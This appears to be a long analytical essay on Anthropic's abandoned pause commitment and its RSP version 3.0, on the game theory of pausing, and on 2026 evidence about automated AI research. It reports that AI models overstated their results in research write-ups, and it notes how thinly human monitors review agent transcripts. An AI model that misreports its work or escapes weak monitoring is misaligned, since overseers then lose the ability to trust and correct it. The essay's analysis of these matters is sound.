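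Anthropic added that it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that customers would keep access to existing models during one. But the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI, the company might also loosen its restrictions substantially. Ordinary competition did not justify doing so, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' language models posing catastrophic risks "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

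In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. In March 2025, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

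### What the policy was meant to achieve

Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation group METR develop the general idea of such policies in 2023, describes more modest aims. A company that has publicly called a model unsafe without certain safeguards will work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. Once several companies use a safeguard, legislators can more easily require it. Karnofsky also hoped that linking test results to specific dangers would help people agree on how risky the models were. He maintains that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal, and none of these aims needs an unbreakable promise.

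Some of this happened. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. To meet it, the company built classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something like the RSP. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, write that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and they trace parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act to these frameworks. The hoped-for agreement about risk mostly did not happen.

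Karnofsky's account is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement to the British government that the pause commitment was the policy's most notable aspect. Someone who read that statement could hardly have guessed that a pause was not one of the policy's main purposes. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this.

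Anthropic had already weakened the promise in the second version of the policy, from October 2024, by widening the emergency exception. If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. Anthropic had ruled out this excuse in a 2023 footnote, but within about thirteen months it had at least partly accepted it.

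Anthropic's record on smaller changes is mixed. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered the threat from any sophisticated insiders. It argued that weapons misuse would come mainly from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, so a few employees capable of theft made little difference. That may be right, but the timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 that same month and had to meet the standard.

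By early 2026 the threshold for automated research was the difficult one to assess. The policy then in force required extra safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

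### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the promise to pause whenever safeguards fall behind. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is clearest for automated research. A model meets the new threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The table compares Anthropic's own plan for that point with its recommendations.

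| Concern | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or outside misuse | Ambitious research projects on security, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards | A strong argument that even groups backed by leading states could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |
| Misuse by insiders | Central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems search for signs of trouble | A strong argument that no employee could do so either, including the chief executive |
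| Dangerous aims in the AI itself | Systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and inner workings | A strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |
| Outside scrutiny | Published Risk Reports, with at least one external reviewer | Third parties, ideally with government backing, that decide whether the arguments are good enough |

The middle column lists work to do, while the right-hand column mostly lists results to achieve. A developer can do all the work and still be unable to show that its model is safe. In that case, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause, at least on paper, whereas version 3.0 requires it to report the gap. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The existing ASL-3 protections stay in place whatever competitors do.

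Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix. In that appendix, a "highly capable" model is one at the new threshold for automated research.

| Circumstances | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
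| "Strong evidence" exists that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that its risks are contained | To match or exceed their level of safety | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic makes no promise for the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Even a clear lead obliges Anthropic to act only if it has clear evidence of that lead, which is hard to get because companies know little about their competitors' unreleased models. Karnofsky expects this appendix to have little effect, good or bad, and sees it more as a signal of intentions than as a solution to the coordination problem.

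In April Anthropic added a sentence saying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It already had that freedom, as any company does. By 8 July, when version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect, the company had revised the new text four times.

### Anthropic's reasons and the reaction

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what developers do collectively. It writes in version 3.0 that if a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Whether that is true is a separate dispute, which became much sharper in November 2026.

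In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) described three further difficulties. First, the thresholds turned out to be blurred. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

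Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy could force the company to stop, so they were under great pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. This is a strong argument against the old design, but he is also admitting that the people who applied the tests had a reason to want a particular answer, as critics had suspected.

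Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more favourable. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have put it behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they prefer as the most honest option. Their preference rests partly on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If Anthropic would have paused, dropping the promise was a real loss.

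They still have several worries. A company that publishes a report admitting to unacceptable risk will attract much less attention than one that stops work, so the world loses a possible warning. Other companies may weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework. They also point out a less obvious change. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

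In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher about trust. He agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but argues that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and that its staff had encouraged them to. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the relevant sentence in bold. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

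Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, considers that quotation a poor example, but he conceded to critics that the 2023 text and many employees' statements gave "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified. He counts himself among those who showed poor judgement. Because Thomas supports version 3.0, his concession is good evidence that careless reading was not the only cause of the misunderstanding.

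Habryka, one of the critics, calls the old policy unworkable and agrees with abandoning it, but still wants Anthropic held to account for breaking its word. These positions are consistent, because if a company faces no consequences for dropping a promise that has become inconvenient, nobody has grounds to rely on its next one. Mowshowitz proposes calling such statements "intentions" instead of "commitments". He says a long pause that significantly hurt Anthropic would change his mind about the company.

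### Why the promise was hard to believe

The image of the mast comes from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas. This worked because only the sailors could release him. The credibility objection is mainly that Anthropic could release itself from its promise to pause. The same objection applies to any developer that promises to stop under conditions it has written itself.

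Such a developer can leave the terms vague. Thomas thinks that none of the versions made clear how strictly readers should take the word "commitment", and that the early ones contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". The developer also judges whether the condition applies, often from tests that only its own staff can run, and the verdict on Opus 4.6 shows how much room for judgement that leaves. It can also amend the promise, which is hardest to keep just when it applies, because investors who have paid for growth add to the pressure from rivals.

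Each of these powers has a reasonable defence. Nobody outside the company knew enough in 2023 to write better terms, and a rule that the company can never correct may become harmful. But together, these powers make a sincere promise look the same as an empty one until the condition is met, because until then a company can publish either without giving anything up.

The withdrawal supports part of this objection. Anthropic removed the promise before it became hard to keep, and its board needed nobody else's consent to do so. People who had doubted the promise from the start predicted this better than those who had trusted it. Anthropic's leaders take the danger seriously, so companies that care less would probably be no better at keeping such a promise.

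The withdrawal is weaker evidence about Anthropic's intentions. The company may well have meant the promise in 2023 and changed its mind as competition increased. The withdrawal also doesn't show what Anthropic would have done at the threshold, because the company never found that a model needed safeguards it could not provide. When the ASL-3 safeguards came due, Anthropic put them in place, although it had just narrowed their terms. No outsider could enforce this promise, so its failure is little evidence about promises that outsiders can enforce.

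### Two developers and two sets of payoffs

A developer may also break a promise because it does not trust its rivals to keep theirs. How far trust would help depends on what each developer wants, as a simple game illustrates. Two equally advanced developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters except where a calculation uses the numbers. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher is better.

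In the first version, a developer does best by racing while the other pauses.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would keep a promise to pause.

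In the second version, a developer would rather pause together than win a race.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 4 by pausing if B pauses, against 3 by racing. If B races, A still does better to race. The same is true for B, so this is an assurance game, which can settle with both pausing or both racing. Let q be the probability that B pauses. A expects 4q from pausing and 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1, from racing, so pausing is better when q is above one half. With these numbers, two developers who both want a pause will race if each thinks the other is 40% likely to pause, but will pause if each thinks the other is 60% likely to. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3q from pausing and 3q + 1 from racing, so racing is better by 1 however likely B is to pause.

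Anthropic's warning about pausing while others continue fits both versions of the game, because a lone pause is the worst outcome for a developer in each. The versions differ in what a developer would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped. In the appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay if necessary to match competitors who can all show that their risks are contained. Kaplan likewise told *Time* that if all competitors were "transparently doing the right thing", Anthropic would do as well or better. Anthropic therefore claims to have the preferences of the assurance game. In 2023, it went further and promised to pause even if the other developer raced, which meant accepting the payoff of 0.

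Anthropic takes a darker view of its rivals. Karnofsky thinks that if a leading company paused, some companies not far behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. Such a company has prisoner's dilemma preferences, or worse ones, because a company that is behind may prefer a race even to a pause that binds everyone. Suppose A has the payoffs in the second table and B has those in the first. B races whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, even though it wants a joint pause, and both end up with 1.

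The remedy therefore depends on whether the rivals would also stop if they were assured that others would. If so, reliable verification might be enough, because it would give them evidence about one another. If some would race regardless, somebody has to change their incentives, most obviously a government that can punish racing. Anthropic's statements are also weak evidence about its own preferences. A company that intended to race would still have reason to say it would stop if others did, because a rival might believe it and stop first.

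The tables also leave out time. Developers that face the same choice repeatedly can punish one another for cheating, which can make pausing rational even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both pause each year until one cheats, and both race every year after that. A developer that cheats gets 4 that year and 1 every year after, while each gets 3 a year if both keep pausing. Keeping the agreement is rational if the chance that the game continues for another year is at least one in three. An intelligence explosion would weaken this deterrent, because the first developer to automate its research might gain a lead so large that nobody could punish it.

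### Making a promise more believable

A developer that cares only about its own losses will keep a promise to pause if p × L is greater than C, where C is what it would lose by pausing, L is what it would lose if others found that it had broken the promise, and p is the chance that they would find out. Consciences and internal disputes also affect what real companies do, but the condition is useful because people have proposed ways to change each of the three quantities.

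Suppose pausing would cost a company $6 billion, and being caught cheating would cost it $8 billion in lost customers, staff and goodwill. If the chance of being caught is one half, the expected loss from cheating is $4 billion, so the company cheats. A law with a $5 billion fine raises the expected loss to $6.5 billion, so the company pauses. Even without the fine, outside evaluators who raise the chance of being caught to 90% increase the expected loss to $7.2 billion, and the company again pauses. The company could also prepare in advance and reduce the cost of pausing to $3.5 billion. It would then pause without a fine or outside evaluators, because pausing would cost less than the original $4 billion expected loss.

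A law also binds rivals at the same time, so it can change the competition between developers as well as the penalty for breaking a commitment. The laws so far do much less. Anthropic describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as starting to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Karnofsky does not think legislators have come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and keeps the RSP voluntary.

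Outside evaluators address the problem that the developer judges itself. They can reveal that it has continued past its limit, but cannot make it stop. Under version 3.0, external reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report and must protect confidential information, but are otherwise free to publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treats them. They must have no financial interest in the company. But Anthropic chooses them, and it has to use them only when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. In April Anthropic made the arrangement somewhat more independent by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside the company.

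In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause. This was the beginning of a costly step taken in advance. To be convincing, such a step has to be visible and hard to undo. A developer could hold enough cash to cover six months without a new model, or write contracts that let it postpone deliveries without penalty. It could also deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if evaluators found that it had trained past an agreed limit. These steps cost a company much more if it never means to pause than if it does, so they help outsiders tell the two kinds of company apart. Williams and Freund suggest a cheaper measure of the same kind, a guaranteed minimum of staff or spending for the safety goals Anthropic has set itself.

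None of this would have saved the 2023 promise if Anthropic could still have amended it. Anthropic changed the text in public rather than cheating in secret, which turned a possible breach into a revision and made the penalty much smaller. Under Version 3.0, the board can still amend the policy after consulting the trust, and it does not need the trust's agreement. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did in February.

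A developer could give up some of that freedom by announcing that any weakening of its policy will take effect only after a year, or only with the consent of trustees or a regulator. Rivals could then rely on the promise for at least the notice period. But the rule may be mistaken, which is the concern that led Karnofsky to give up on binding commitments, and a year is a long time to follow a bad rule in a field that changes this fast. Requiring outside consent would handle this problem better than a fixed delay, provided that those who give it know enough about the models and the competition to tell a mistaken rule from an inconvenient one.

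## 2024 to late 2026: how much of AI research is automated

In February 2026 Anthropic had trouble telling whether one of its models could replace an entry-level researcher. Better evidence appeared over the following ten months. Anthropic published data on how its staff use Claude, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also released some figures. Outside researchers ran tests and, in one case, spent eleven weeks inside a company. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and beat skilled people at some experiments with a fixed goal. They have a mixed record of deciding what to try next and a poor record of inventing something new that experts accept.

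### Writing code

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code added to the company's shared codebase. Anthropic put the share at more than 80% for May 2026. In a securities filing that October, it reported over 90% for September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

Part of that rise may come from a difference in counting. The 80% figure covers only production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The other 20% includes lines by Claude that the tracing missed and files that software generated automatically, so people typed less than a fifth of the code. By June the company's leaders were already estimating 90% or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code.

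Output per engineer has grown even more sharply. The number of lines merged per engineer per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024, and in the third quarter the figure was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to the October filing. If these two figures count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Useful work probably did not rise that much, and Anthropic said that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

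One reason is that once writing code takes almost no effort, people ask for things they would never have written themselves. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000 in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer who supervised the work thought it would have taken a person four years. But no manager would have assigned someone to spend four years on it, so Anthropic gained a more reliable system without saving four years of labour.

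Programming is also only part of an engineer's job. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, analysed what the eightfold figure implies about researchers' speed, and the discussion of his analysis includes a limiting case. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and each piece of useful work needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on everything else, but they would finish only twice as many pieces of work and produce only twice as much code. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code means that each piece of work now involves far more code, or that engineers are doing a different mix of work.

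Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. Claude wrote code faster than people could review it, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Anthropic also has Claude rate coding sessions. A session succeeds if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two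 or three days. These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because one Claude is judging another, users may overlook errors, and staff may bring different problems to Claude as they learn what it does well.

People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers did real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys. Trials have also become harder to run because many developers now refuse to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, a trial will understate the benefit.

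Anthropic has still relied on surveys. In March 2026 it asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR considered that survey's results little evidence about the overall level of risk.

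### Longer tasks

Another measure of AI's progress at engineering is the length of the tasks it can finish. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

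That is a 180-fold increase in two years, or a doubling about every three months. Anthropic says the general trend is a doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the compute they spend on reinforcement learning, and that once this compute takes up a sizeable part of their budgets, it can no longer grow so much faster than those budgets.

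A model with a 12-hour result fails half the time on tasks of that length, so someone can't leave it alone for 12 hours and rely on what it produces. The measure has also become less precise at the top of its range. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR didn't have enough harder ones to measure its limit well. Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration of those months might therefore be a statistical artefact. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's limit was at least 16 hours, which was near the maximum METR's tasks could measure.

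The tasks are also well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while research is often none of these. A model that can fix a bug in a training program within a day, when a test can confirm the fix, may still be unable to make useful progress in a day on finding out why a new model is worse at chemistry than the last one.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

AI systems do best when someone else has chosen the question and the measure of success. The simplest such research task is reproducing a published result. In CORE-Bench, a standard test of this skill, a model receives a paper's code and data and must rerun the work to confirm the findings. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

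Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

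This does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The gain depends on how much waste was in the starting code, and Anthropic's engineers have presumably removed most of the easy waste from the code for its largest training runs. The human comparison also stops at eight hours, so it doesn't show what a person could do in a week. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because every model starts from the same code.

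In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weaker models supervising stronger ones, AI agents chose their own experiments. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score measures how much of the stronger model's advantage remains when it learns from the weaker one. For example, if the weaker model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and the stronger model gets 80 right after learning from correct answers but 70 after learning from the weaker model, the method has recovered half of the gap.

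Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%. In the imaginary example, the researchers' result would be 64.6 correct answers and the agents' would be 79.4. The agents worked for 800 cumulative hours, shared their findings with one another, and used about $18,000 of compute.

The agents had far more time than the people, since two researchers working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours. But a company can buy agent time whenever it likes, and $18,000 is very little for a frontier developer. The more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Many agents working to improve one score can find methods that suit the particular models and data used to calculate it. Somebody has to test a method on other models and data to find out whether it is more general, and testing it at full size can cost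 much more than discovering it did.

### Choosing what to try next

Everyday research consists largely of small decisions about what to do next. To test how well Claude makes them, Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers took a detour while using Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. The moments came from real sessions between January and March 2026. Anthropic showed several Claude models only what had happened before each moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated the model's idea better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

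The selection favours the models, because at each of these moments the researcher had made a poor choice and many alternatives would have been better. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This result also makes it less likely that the judge favours whatever another Claude writes.

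How a model would do over a whole project depends on how often researchers go wrong. Let f be the share of their decisions that start a detour. If the two samples are typical, then:

share of decisions at which the model does better = 0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

The model would have the better suggestion half the time only if f were about 0.68, meaning that researchers went astray in about two out of three decisions. Good researchers presumably do better than that. The calculation is rough because Anthropic chose clear cases of both kinds, and many real decisions fall in between. The test is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it has overtaken its users'.

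*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reports a result more favourable to AI. It tested research taste separately from programming skill by having Claude Opus 5.5 design the experiments and draw the conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The paper compared the model with a demanding baseline, the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, so it would need about 43 hours of chip time to reach a result that took the best expert 100 hours.

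That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so on this trend models would have matched the best of the experts only about four months before Opus 5.5. This matters for one of the main objections to an intelligence explosion, that automated researchers would run short of chips for their experiments, because a model that learns more from each experiment needs fewer of them. But there were only eight tasks, and each came with its question already set. Recruited experts may also know a problem less well than people who have worked on it for years. Chan and colleagues cite similar work in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

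### Whole research projects

Fewer tests measure whether AI can take a project from a question to a new and correct result. Chan and colleagues describe an early success in which an automated system generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, so the result was more a proof of concept than evidence that AI can do the work of a good researcher.

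In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

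Any test of this kind needs a human discovery that is not in the model's training data, and the newest models have usually been trained on the most material. A failure may therefore come from a model that is already out of date, which is a considerable weakness in a field where efficiency at choosing experiments doubles in three months. Even so, 2% and 15% are far from success, and the models had a clear target.

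Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This would be a serious problem for automated research even if the models were good at everything else. If a hundred agents each report a promising improvement and only five are real, somebody has to repeat the experiments to find those five. That takes chip time and the attention of people the agents were meant to free for other work.

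In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other scientists had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and scientists may judge an unfamiliar approach to their own question harshly. But these scientists knew the questions best, and their verdict fits the rest of the evidence, which suggests that carrying out the work is no longer the main difficulty. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, told the Associated Press that years of attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

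In both the weak-supervision project and the Epoch AI study, agents had a numerical target and freedom to choose their experiments, but they nearly closed the gap in the weak-supervision project and made barely any progress in the Epoch AI study. The difference may be that many adjustments can add up to a good score on the weak-supervision problem, while the Epoch AI problem needed one particular insight. If most progress comes from many small improvements, as Anthropic argues, problems like the weak-supervision one are more representative of AI research. Nobody has measured how much of the field's progress comes from small improvements and how much from particular insights.

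### What the companies estimate

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its overall research and development Claude does. Its *R&D Automation Index* rates each kind of work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow what happens inside frontier AI companies.

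Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks for July 2026 from its internal records, including Slack messages. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level of automation. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous on any of it.

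The index covers far more ordinary work than a benchmark can, but it relies on Claude to judge its own contribution from documents that staff wrote for other purposes. Work handed to an agent may leave a long written record, while thinking about a problem on a walk leaves none. A task that AI leads is also not necessarily important. Preparing a hundred charts and deciding to abandon a training method are both research tasks, but only the second might change what the company does next year.

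Human supervision of the agents is also quite limited. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of these reach a person. Another system checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. These low numbers could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss most of the problems.

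On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition leaves out most of what distinguishes a promising intern, such as noticing that the assigned question is the wrong one. OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge the results, and that the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as much as its measures of activity. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

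In a follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI sorted its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, the number of experiments and the company's version of a general index of AI capability. Only the index comes close to measuring what the research achieved. The other two can rise without any more progress, for example if a team runs twice as many experiments but learns half as much from each.

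Most of these figures come from companies that choose what to publish. A report on their efforts to build self-improving AI appeared in October, and *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented it as a rare look at the work.

### How much faster progress has become

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised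 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

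Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on which models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that an outsider who looks only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Public benchmarks can therefore lag behind progress inside a company, at least while its best models remain unreleased.

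METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other causes were more important in late 2025. AI can evidently double the pace even though METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life" there.

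Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. However, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their conclusion.

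In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and to investment in its organisation.

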